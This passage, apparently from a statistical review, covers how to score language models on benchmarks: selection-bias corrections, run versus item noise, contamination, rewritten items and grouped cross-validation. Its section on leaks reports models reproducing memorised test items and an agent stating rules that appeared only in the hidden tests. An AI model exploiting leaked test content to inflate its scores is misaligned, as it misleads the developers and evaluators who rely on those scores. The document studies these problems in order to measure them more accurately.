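Xu and colleagues tested the correction on the random half-splits in which the winner's score had dropped by an average of 2.38 points. They calculated the correction from the first half alone and compared the corrected score with the winner's score on the second half. The average error fell to 0.73 points, but the reduction varied by benchmark. The error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.83 to 3.22 points on LiveBench instruction following, where each half had 25 tasks.

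A second test used 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the researchers knew every system's true score. The table shows the average bias and root mean squared error of the winner's score. Root mean squared error measures the typical size of the error and reflects both bias and random variation.

| Correction | Remaining bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
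| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Bootstrap with full-size resamples | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes, which pulls every score towards the average | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Average drop over 200 half-splits, rescaled to the full benchmark | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The last method removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied more from one benchmark to the next. After any of the four corrections, most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which no correction for selection can remove.

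RULER's correction can also be too large when the winner is clearly better. In a simulation of two systems whose true scores were ten points apart, selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points.

RULER's theory assumes independent tasks, but SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 repositories, so Xu and colleagues also tried resampling schemes that account for this grouping. Sampling within each repository, which keeps the mix of repositories fixed, raised the correction for first place from 1.12 to 1.20 points. Applying one random multiplier to all of a repository's tasks gave a correction of 1.16 points.

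This is only partly reassuring, because the last comparison changes two things at once. The version with repository multipliers corresponds to full-size resampling, which gave smaller corrections than RULER in the simulation (an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.20), so the similar totals could hide some effect of the repositories. The ranking was more sensitive, and the group of systems that RULER could not clearly separate from the leaders shrank from 13 to 4. On Tau2 Telecom, grouping the tasks into three types of customer problem raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though three groups are far too few for a reliable estimate.

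### Averaging over repeated splits

The result of a single split depends partly on chance. In the example with three systems, about 31% of noise draws would put B ahead of A, so two analysts with the same data could recommend different systems. Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable, but the splits reuse the same items, so their results are not independent and the usual standard error of the mean does not apply.

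*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for such averages. The theorem requires i.i.d. observations and a trained model that approaches some limit, at any speed, as the data grow. When systems are exactly tied, the choice between them may never approach a limit, because more items do not settle which is better. Fava also warns that ordinary normal intervals can contain the true value too rarely when comparing the performance of two models, and develops a separate method for that case.

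The average also differs slightly from what a developer usually needs to know, which is how well the one deployed model will perform. It estimates the average performance of all the models trained on the different splits.

Zhang and colleagues use repeated splits to evaluate language models after a search for better prompts. Their method, SIREN, takes the shortlist of configurations from the search and a pool of items that the search did not use. It randomly splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for each configuration and the other half to compute the weighted average of the configurations' scores. SIREN reports the mean of the ten averages, with a bootstrap interval that accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the scores.

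The weights come from a softmax function:

weight of configuration k = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sₖ is the configuration's score in the scoring half, between 0 and 1, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This τ is unrelated to the one in thinning. Smooth weights make the intervals more reliable. In simulations with two configurations of similar quality, 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when each split picked a single winner, but at least 93.7% of the time with softmax weights. When each split picks a winner, a small change in the scores can switch the choice completely, and the bootstrap misses this source of variation.

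The main experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. Suppose one configuration scores 40% and nine others score 30%. The best one receives a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%, so the weighted score is 31.1%. This is a fair estimate for someone who deploys a configuration at random with those weights, but a developer who plans to deploy the best one wants to know its own score, which is 40%.

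### What the prompt-search experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They combined the two subjects with two search methods, 11 open-weight models and four search budgets, for a total of 176 cases. They compared four reporting methods, first against the target that SIREN estimates and then against a target that matched each method's way of choosing.

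| What the developer reports | Average error against SIREN's target (points) | Average error against its own target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| The winner of one half, scored on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The average of ten such splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The highest score differs from SIREN's target mainly because the target is close to the shortlist's average, and the shortlist's best configuration is better than that average. Most of the gap in the first column therefore disappears in the second, and the winner's curse is smaller than the first column alone would suggest.

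The researchers calculated the targets in the second column by treating the observed table of results as the whole population and drawing new samples from it. In that population, the configuration with the highest observed score is the best by definition. The 0.22 points therefore measure the loss from sometimes choosing a worse configuration with a new sample. They leave out any luck that had already inflated the observed table, so the second column does not show that the highest score is safe to report.

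The simulations give clearer evidence because the true scores were known. When every configuration was equally good, the highest score on 500 items was 1.5 points too high with three configurations and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's bias stayed within 0.4 points. In 94% of cases, a developer who tried 50 configurations would appear to beat an equally good rival who tried three.

SIREN's intervals describe one completed search and its shortlist. They are less certain to be informative about θ(B), the expected result of running the whole search again and deploying what it returns. Zhang and colleagues reran a search ten times for one model on the law questions. SIREN had estimated 34.96% after the first search, and the configurations returned by the ten searches averaged 35.20% on separate items. These figures are close, but the 95% interval for the difference between the first search's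 weighted shortlist and the ten returned configurations ran from −2.98 to 1.89 points, too wide to show that the two targets agree to within one point.

### Which method fits which decision

| Method | What the developer deploys | What the reported score estimates | What must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split of the items, or approximate thinning | The winner on part of the information | That system's score on new items | The items, or whole groups of them |
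| RULER | The winner on all the items | The average true score of systems that reach first place in this way | The tasks |
| SIREN | A configuration drawn at random using the weights | The average score of that random choice on new items | The items in the separate pool, from each other and from the search |

These targets differ most when the decision is close. A split gives a score and an interval that are valid for whichever system won, but it may lead the developer to choose a worse system. RULER lets the developer use all the data to choose, but its correction applies to the top rank rather than to the particular system that holds it. It also gives no confidence interval for that system's true score. SIREN's target avoids the instability of picking a single winner, but it describes a deployment rule that few developers would follow.

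No published study appears to have applied thinning or fission directly to language-model scores. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cite the work on thinning or fission, although Zhang and colleagues cite Tian and Taylor's earlier method of selecting models with noisy data. The case for thinning a leaderboard therefore rests on large-sample theory and on thinning's close relation to splitting the items, which Xu and colleagues tested on real benchmarks.

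A developer with item-level results and a clear leader can choose using all the items and then apply a correction. If the leaders are close and the developer needs a trustworthy interval for the system it ships, testing that system on fresh items is better than any of these methods, because it doesn't change the original choice or reduce its precision.

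## What an independent copy of the scores can test

Splitting repeated runs and thinning benchmark averages both give a developer a second score for the same system. What that score can test depends on which parts of it differ from the first by chance. A system's score on a benchmark has four components:

score = μ + b + I + R.

Here μ is the system's true pass rate on new items from the same source, and b is any gain on the benchmark's items from training on them. I is the chance error from which items the benchmark included, and R is the chance error from the runs.

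Two scores are independent only if no source of randomness affects both. When a developer has ten runs per item and puts five in each half, the halves have separate R but share I, because they use the same items. The test half therefore shows how the system would do if it tried those items again.

In approximate thinning of the averages, the analyst uses the spread of scores between items to set the amount of noise. This spread reflects both I and R, so both become independent between the parts. If the systems do not depend on the items, a test part with half of the information behaves like a score on half as many new items from the same source.

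Neither procedure removes b. The noise is added to the results after the system has answered the questions, so if the developer used an item for training, its inflated pass rate appears in both parts. Randomly assigning whole items to the two parts has the same weakness, because about half of the memorised items end up in each.

| How the developer gets the second score | Luck of the runs (R) | Luck of the items (I) | Gain from training on the items (b) |
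|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the runs on each item | Independent | Shared | In both scores |
| Thins the averages, or splits the items at random | Independent | Independent | In both scores |
| Collects new items from the same source | Independent | Independent | Absent from the second score |

### Run noise and item noise

For n items with K runs each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average score as

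(item variance + run variance / K) / n.

An evaluation might have 500 items with ten runs each, a mean pass rate of 0.7, and a variance of 0.12 between the items' pass rates. A single pass or fail with mean 0.7 has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the run variance is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. Averaging ten runs reduces the run variance to 0.009, so the standard error of the score is √((0.12 + 0.009)/500), or about 1.6 percentage points. Run noise alone would give √(0.009/500), or about 0.4 points, and the draw of items alone would give √(0.12/500), or about 1.5 points.

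With five runs in each half, the correlation between the half-scores across draws of items is

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.09/5) = 0.87.

If the 500 items happen to suit the system, the scores in both halves will be too high. More runs make the halves even more alike, and with 50 runs in each, the correlation is 0.99.

Each half-score has a standard error of 1.7 points for new items, compared with 2.3 points for each part of an evenly thinned average. The half-scores look more precise, but the second half-score adds little information about new items.

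Removing the randomness from the system's answers does not help. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so the item variance is 1/12. If the developer sets the sampling temperature to zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. Every item then becomes a certain pass or fail, and the item variance triples to 1/4. Splitting repeated runs would then produce two identical halves.

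Two benchmarks with the same average score can also differ in how much of their noise comes from the runs. NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on word problems about tables than on logical fallacies, but their scores varied more from problem to problem. A pass/fail score with mean 0.83 has a total variance of 0.14, so less variance between runs means more between items. If the runs were split into two parts, both parts would contain the same items, so they would share more noise on the table problems than on the logical fallacies.

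Benchmarks with few items and many runs are especially vulnerable. *FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of merging several language models into one. Its mathematics tests include the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a school competition, with 30 problems each and 16 runs per problem. If the pass rates had the same mean and variance as in the 500-item example, run noise would contribute 1.4 points to the standard error for one edition, and the draw of problems would contribute 6.3 points. Scores from two halves of eight runs each would have a correlation of 0.91. Cai and colleagues chose settings and model checkpoints with quick evaluations on five benchmarks, then evaluated the chosen models on all eight. Saving half the runs for the final evaluation would protect such a choice from lucky runs, but hardly from settings that happen to suit the 30 problems.

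Comparing two similar systems on the same items reduces the problem, because much of the item noise affects both systems and cancels in the difference. Wang finds that run noise is usually larger than item noise in such comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the item component of the standard error was typically less than half the run component. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about one sixth of the run component.

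With a ratio of one sixth and five runs in each half, the two estimates of the difference have a correlation of 0.12. Splitting the runs therefore removes most of the luck from a comparison between two versions of one model, even though it removes very little from either version's score. The developer needs to measure the item noise in the difference before relying on this result, because systems with different strengths may share much less item noise.

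### When the same items are the right target

Splitting the runs is appropriate when, for example, a system must be certified on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 tasks and requires a system to pass at least 68% of attempts. A developer tries several configurations, chooses one using five runs per task, and tests it with the other five. With the variances above, the test score has a standard error of 0.6 points for those tasks, so the 90% interval extends 1.0 point either way. An interval for new tasks would extend 2.7 points either way, which is wider than necessary because the requirement covers only the published tasks.

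Training on the published tasks would not bias this result. But if the regulator meant the tasks to represent a wider range of work, the suite would no longer measure performance on that wider range.

Wang mentions another case, where the items are important open problems. A mathematician who wants a proof of a particular conjecture doesn't need the system to prove similar ones.

Thinning itself tests the right thing in some survey problems. For example, the US Census Bureau estimates poverty in every county, and federal programmes used such estimates to allocate more than $14 billion in 2013, so the estimate for each county matters. Kawano and colleagues explain that holding out a county removes the only direct evidence about it, so the test measures how well a model extrapolates to places without a survey. Thinning instead tests how well the model improves the estimates for places that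 have one.

### Error at the same inputs and at new inputs

Statisticians have long made a similar distinction in regression, where a model predicts an outcome y from inputs x. Much of the classical work, including that of Mallows in 1973 and Efron in 1986, treats the inputs as fixed and asks how well a model would predict new outcomes at the same inputs. Others, including Breiman and Spector in 1992, asked about new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, connect the two approaches. They define

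same-input error = E[(1/n) Σ (ỹᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²]

new-input error = E[(y₀ − f̂(x₀))²],

where f̂ is the fitted model, ỹᵢ is a new outcome at the training input xᵢ, and x₀ and y₀ are a new input and its outcome.

For least squares regression, the training error understates the same-input error by 2σ²p/n on average, where p is the number of predictors, n the number of observations and σ² the noise variance. Mallows's method adds this amount back. It does not account for the change in error when the model predicts at inputs that were not used to fit it.

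Suppose there are 100 observations and 50 normally distributed predictors, the linear model is correct, and the noise has variance 1. The expected training error is 0.50, the same-input error is 1.50, and the new-input error is 1 + 50/(100 − 50 − 1), or 2.02. An analyst who corrected for overfitting at the original inputs would understate the error at new inputs by about a quarter. With ten predictors, the same-input and new-input errors are nearly equal, at 1.10 and 1.11.

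Rosset and Tibshirani prove that new-input error is never smaller than same-input error for least squares, provided that the noise does not depend on the inputs. They also found that this does not always hold for ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. When the shrinkage is strong, predictions can vary less at new inputs than at the original ones, and the total error can be smaller too. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model repeatedly, each time omitting a different observation and predicting it, estimates the new-input error with almost no bias but considerable variance.

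Thinning the outcomes of a regression leaves each input in both parts, so the test part measures error on the same inputs used in training. To measure error on new inputs, the analyst has to hold out whole observations or separately estimate the difference between the two errors. That difference depends on the kind of model. Models that predict covariances, for example, needed new estimators of both errors, which *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses* (2025) develops.

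In a benchmark, the item is the input and the result of a run is the outcome. If a developer finished a system without using the items, the system's expected score on them is the same as on other random draws from the same source. The noise in thinned averages can therefore stand in for new items. Once the developer trains on the items, the system depends on them as a fitted regression depends on its inputs, and its success on them no longer reliably indicates how it will do on others.

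### Why a memorised benchmark stays inflated

Suppose a system would pass 60% of new items but has memorised the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 500 items. It passes all 200 and 60% of the rest, for a score of 76%. If an analyst thins that score, each part averages 76% on the original scale. Splitting the items at random also gives halves that average 76%, because each half has about 100 memorised items.

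The two parts can be independent and still give the same wrong result. Memorisation may even make their results agree more closely, because memorised items pass every time. With one run per item, the standard error falls from 2.2 points at the uninflated score of 60% to 1.9 points at the inflated score of 76%. If the other candidates have not seen the items, the system that memorised them will tend to score highest in the training part, and the test part will support choosing it.

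Recent evidence suggests that some developers train models on very large shares of popular benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then produced other questions from the same test set, in order, with the correct answers. One copied a reference program, including a spelling mistake.

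The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the generated text contained the complete question, all its options or context, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. A programming problem counted only if the model reproduced the benchmark's own solution, not a different program that worked. They did not count the question the model was answering or the solved examples in its prompt.

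The table shows the share of leaked items on four of the 20 benchmarks: HumanEval (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). The last column gives the average score on all 20 before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA-Main | Average score, before → after |
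|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 78.0 → 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 79.9 → 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 80.0 → 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 34.6% | 85.2 → 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first place to last when items marked as leaked earned no credit. The adjusted scores don't estimate ability, because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items could still earn credit, so it passed about 86% of the items that the researchers had not marked as leaked. On OpenBookQA, it passed 97% of the unmarked items.

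These high scores may mean that the model is good at such questions, or that it memorised items it did not happen to write out. The researchers note that finding no matches does not show that the training data were clean. Matches can also mislead. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, but its items come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other. No way of splitting the existing scores can show whether a model memorised the items or is able to solve them.

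Leaks can also involve the scoring rules. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, the same researchers looked for cases where a model, while solving a task, stated a rule that appeared in the hidden tests but not in the instructions. They found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers had Kimi-K3.1-Pro list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Repeating the run or thinning its score would not remove that advantage.

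### When training on some items raises scores on the rest

A developer who knows which test items leaked could compare a model's scores on those items with its scores on the rest. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers deliberately created this situation by training models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and leaving out the other 659. The comparison is clean only if training on the leaked questions does not also improve performance on the ones left out.

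In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and evaluated it on both halves. The model originally passed 66.0% of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. After training on exact copies of half the items, it passed 87.9% of that half and 87.3% of the other. Training on versions with the same logic but different surface details had nearly the same effect. Scores on a related benchmark of detective stories barely changed, but the model scored near chance there, so that benchmark would not have readily shown a wider improvement.

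The pattern depends on the benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, training on exact copies raised the pass rate from 46.4% to 63.0% on the training half but only to 48.8% on the other half. Training on reworked versions raised the pass rate to 55.1% on the training half and 53.6% on the other. It also raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of this training evidently taught programming skills that were useful beyond MBPP.

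The high score on the unseen half of MuSR correctly predicts performance on more problems of the MuSR type. It is misleading as a measure of reasoning in general, because whatever the items have in common appears in both halves of a random split.

Spiesberger and colleagues found that ordinary training data contain many items with the same content as test questions. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. Every MBPP problem had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters, which look for matching strings of text, removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

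To estimate the effect at a realistic rate, the researchers added four reworked versions of each of 125 MuSR items to a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the reworked versions. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the score of the model trained without them fell during training.

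### Adding noise to the items

One objection is that the analyst could add noise to the items instead of the scores, by paraphrasing each question or replacing its numbers. If adding noise can split a count into independent parts, perhaps it can split a question too.

Thinning requires a known family of distributions, and nobody has one for the text of exam questions. A paraphrase is meant to keep most of the original question's content, so the two are strongly dependent. If a model has memorised a question, thinning also comes too late, because the developer used the whole question before anyone added noise.

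A rewritten question is a new item, so the evaluator has to show that its answer is correct, that it tests the intended ability, and that success on it does not depend on having seen the original.

Rewording often fails this last condition. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers trained models that process images and text on paraphrased benchmark questions. For each question, they chose the paraphrase that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. The models still had inflated scores on the original benchmark. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that training on the original questions leaves scores on paraphrases unchanged.

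Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, tested that assumption with 20 ways of rewriting benchmarks. They started with ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, contaminated copies of them by training on each of five benchmarks, and compared results item by item. Their first measure, fidelity, is the share of items on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the rewrite. Their second, contamination resistance, is the share of rewritten items on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result.

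No method was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original questions had a resistance of 0.882 after mild contamination. Replacing words with synonyms raised this to 0.888. A combination of six edits raised it to 0.901 but lowered fidelity to 0.686. Translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional entities. On GSM8K, resistance fell slightly after translation, from 0.748 to 0.744.

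Asking a language model to write different questions on the same subject was more reliable. On MMLU and a science benchmark, four such methods scored 0.91 to 0.98 on resistance under mild contamination, but only 0.66 to 0.77 on fidelity.

Low fidelity matters less to an evaluator who wants to estimate performance on new items than to one who wants to preserve the original benchmark and compare new scores with old ones. The first evaluator needs the new items to come from the right population, but doesn't need the old and new results to agree item by item. If a system passes 70% of items and the evaluator replaces each one with an unrelated item from the same source, the old and new results will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, so even a perfect set of new items would have low fidelity.

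Low fidelity can also be a sign of bad questions. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" specified that the election was in the United States, which made the original reference answer wrong. Another method turned a simple question about the products of a chemical reaction into a comparison of several reactions. Someone has to check such items, so producing them automatically saves much less work.

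Versions of a question that change only its numbers are easier to check, because a program can calculate the new answers. They test whether a system can apply the same method to other values. But a system that learned the method from the original question keeps that advantage. The versions also share a template, so an evaluator who makes 100 versions of each of 500 questions has 50,000 questions but only 500 independent templates. The results on all 50,000 depend on which templates the benchmark happened to include.

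### What a drop on rewritten items means

Evaluators often compare a system's scores on original and rewritten items to detect memorisation. *LastingBench* (2025) changed questions so that they contradicted the originals. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the changed questions. This is fairly direct evidence of memorisation, because the original answer no longer fitted the question.

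A lower score on paraphrases is weaker evidence of memorisation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail a paraphrase after passing the original, but in many other cases pass the paraphrase after failing the original. Memorising the original wording would not explain those other cases. Some systems are sensitive to wording. If an evaluator rewrites only the items a system passed, the score will also drop through regression to the mean, since some of those passes were lucky.

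Changing the tasks raises a further problem, because the new versions may be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two agents on 89 software tasks and on versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with the agents having become too specialised in the original tasks, but an increase in difficulty could also explain them. Testing a system that could not have seen the originals would help distinguish the two explanations. If its score also fell by 13 points, a drop of that size would not be evidence of memorisation.

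### Private and newly written items

Private items, such as those in NIST's testing programme, remove b if nobody involved in building the system has used them. An evaluator who sends private items to a model on the developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

Even if a test is kept private, the training data can contain questions with the same content. If the test's author adapted familiar problems, a system may have learned the solutions without anyone leaking the test. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks continuously and reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field. A gain on only one of the two suggests narrow learning.

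New items also need good scoring. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop relying on that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because models had been trained on the tasks' published solutions and because some of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. A private benchmark can have the same fault, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it.

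Writing and checking test questions carefully is expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 questions of GPQA cost more than $120,000. But a small new set can be enough to detect a large inflation of the old score. With the variances in the 500-item example, a score on 100 new items with ten runs each has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the difference between the old and new scores has a standard error of 3.9 points. An inflation of 16 points, as in the example of the memorised items, would be about four times the standard error of that difference.

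Inflation of three points would be much harder to detect. The old score alone has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a three-point difference would be less than two standard errors even with unlimited new items. But a developer who only needs to know how well the system performs can ignore the old score and report the new one.

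## Splitting by group or by time

When new items are too expensive and the existing ones are related, the main alternative to thinning is to put each group of related items entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part. Every group in the test part is then new to the system.

### Which observations belong together

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and SWE-bench Verified takes many tasks from one code repository. Other benchmarks create many items from a small set of originals. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from each template, and *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests built from 60 originals. News articles form groups too. If ten outlets publish nearly the same story, a random split will put some versions in the training part and others in the test part.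 A model could then do well on the test articles by remembering the event, but do badly on events it has never seen.

Running an evaluation can also create groups. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trains classifiers to judge whether a model's reply is harmful. Sixteen models answered each adversarial question, so a classifier could learn to recognise the question instead of judging the reply. The researchers therefore put all replies to a question in the same part.

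An observation can have several links to others. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security product, groups two prompts if they share a source or are near-duplicates. If A is linked to B and B is linked to C, all three go in the same group. When the search finds no links, the group split is just a random split, so getting the same score from both doesn't show whether information leaked between the training and test data.

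Splitting by the most obvious label may still leave related items in both parts. The 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic come in three difficulty levels, but all derive from 100 original questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, first split the templates separately within each level. No template appeared in both parts, but 28 to 37 of the original questions did. Qiu then split by original question instead. The estimated correlation between versions of a template hardly changed for the average pass rate (0.73 before, 0.74 after). It fell from 0.42 to 0.28 for the chance of at least one pass in 16 runs, though both of these estimates were noisy.

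Groups can resemble one another even when they are defined correctly. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), a study of safety decisions by web agents, notes that its group split reduced direct leakage but left similarities between groups in the same family.

### Which future each split imitates

Dhar and colleagues conclude that no split is right for every purpose, because each one tests a different kind of generalisation.

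| Split | Test part | Future it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Observations picked at random | More observations from the same groups and period |
| Leave one group out | All of one group, with each group taking a turn | A new group |
| Leave one observation per group out | One observation from every group, such as all students' scores from one occasion | Another observation from a familiar group |
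| By time | Everything after a certain date | The period that follows immediately |
| By time with a gap | Everything after a certain date, with training data that end some time earlier | A period that starts after a delay |

The gap reduces the dependence caused by errors that persist for a while. Suppose a system's failure rates on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day. The correlation is then 0.21 after a week and 0.04 after two weeks, so a two-week gap makes the parts nearly independent. But a test with a two-week gap would be too pessimistic for a developer who retrains the system every night and deploys it the next morning, because that developer will benefit from the correlation between one day and the next.

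*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2020) describes practical problems with these splits. Leaving out one group at a time fixes the number of rounds, and the result can mislead if the groups differ greatly in size or kind. Leaving out one observation per group requires data from every group on the same occasions. Leaving a gap between training and test data often means discarding data, and test blocks at the edge of a map force the model to extrapolate.

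*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter. The researchers trained a small language model to sort purchases into categories and measured its accuracy on two datasets under four splits.

| Split | First dataset (CA-DGS) | Second dataset (WA-Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.8% | 87.1% |
| Identical items kept together | 40.4% | 83.0% |
| By time | 40.4% | 84.9% |
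| By supplier | 32.6% | 85.8% |

Splitting by supplier was the hardest test on the first dataset but the easiest of the three structured splits on the second. Grouping identical items left near-duplicates and shared brand names in both the training and test parts, so even those scores may overstate the model's accuracy on unfamiliar products. The split by time kept repeat purchases, and on the first dataset the model was right for 53.1% of later purchases whose description had appeared in training and 27.1% of the others. If buyers will keep ordering the same things, a fair test should include the repeats.

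### When a random split is right

Rabinowicz and Rosset turn this idea into a theorem: cross-validation is right on average if the test data relate to the training data in the same way as future data will. In symbols, write T₋ₖ for the data without observation k. For an outcome y with inputs x, the condition is that

the distribution of yₖ given xₖ and T₋ₖ = the distribution of y_new given x_new and T₋ₖ.

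The condition says nothing about independence. Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise the common belief that correlated data always make ordinary cross-validation unsuitable.

Suppose 20 users each rate 11 replies from a chatbot. Users differ in generosity, with a variance of 1, and each rating also contains independent noise with a variance of 1. A program predicts each rating from the average of that user's other ten. Its expected squared error is 1 + 1/10, or 1.1. If the program will predict ratings for the same users, 1.1 is the right figure, even though each user's ratings are correlated. For a new user, the program can use only the other users' average, and its expected squared error is about 2.1. Leaving out one user at a time would also give about 2.1, which is right for new users but almost double the error for existing ones.

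### Correcting cross-validation

Instead of changing the split, Rabinowicz and Rosset keep ordinary cross-validation and add a correction. The squared error (y − ŷ)² contains the term −2yŷ, so the error falls when the outcome y and the prediction ŷ vary together. If they share a group during the test but will not share one in future, the measured error is too low. The other terms have the same average in both situations, which leaves

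correction = 2 × (average covariance of yₖ and ŷₖ in the test − covariance of y_new and ŷ_new in future).

The analyst can calculate this from the covariance matrix of the outcomes when the predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes, as in linear regression.

For example, an analyst has 100 scores with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same passage. The analyst predicts each score from the average of the other 99 and wants to know the error for a question on a new passage.

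| Data | Expected cross-validation error | Correction | Error on a new passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passages, 5 questions each | 0.990 | 0.040 | 1.030 |
| 2 passages, 50 questions each | 0.760 | 0.495 | 1.255 |
| 1 passage, 100 questions | 0.505 | 1.000 | 1.505 |

With 20 passages, the correction is tiny because only four of the 99 other scores come from the same passage. The correction would be larger for a model that recognised each passage and used that passage's other scores.

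The correction can also handle future data that are correlated with the training data in only some ways. For example, if a coding agent will work on new components in the same repositories, the analyst corrects for correlation within components but not within repositories.

Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated 400 observations in eight groups, each with five subgroups, and estimated a model's prediction error in new groups. The true error was 60.00. The corrected estimate averaged 60.14 with known variances and 60.09 with estimated ones, but its standard deviation was 12 to 13, so the estimate from a single dataset could be far off.

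They also used shop transactions to predict how much new customers would spend. In each of 50 rounds, they fitted three models to the purchases of 100 customers and tested them on 900 others. The simplest model, which used only the product category, predicted best. The corrected method selected this model, while ordinary cross-validation selected one with extra details about the customers.

### Extending the correction to classifiers and neural networks

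Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that the same reasoning covers any loss function for a pass/fail outcome. If the prediction is also 0 or 1, the squared error is simply 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the formula above still holds. The difficulty is in calculating the covariance, because a classifier's predictions are not weighted sums of the outcomes. When the future will bring entirely new groups, they estimate it by simulation:

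1. Fit a model in which each group has its own random effect.
2. Use it to generate artificial outcomes for the existing inputs, with new group effects.
3. Retrain the classifier on the artificial outcomes, leaving out one part at a time, and predict the part left out.
4. Repeat many times and calculate the covariance between each prediction and its artificial outcome.

One test compared models with 2, 7 and 10 predictors on 2,000 generated datasets, each with 110 pass/fail observations. Ordinary cross-validation ranked the three models in the reverse of their true order by average error on new groups, while the corrected version ranked them correctly.

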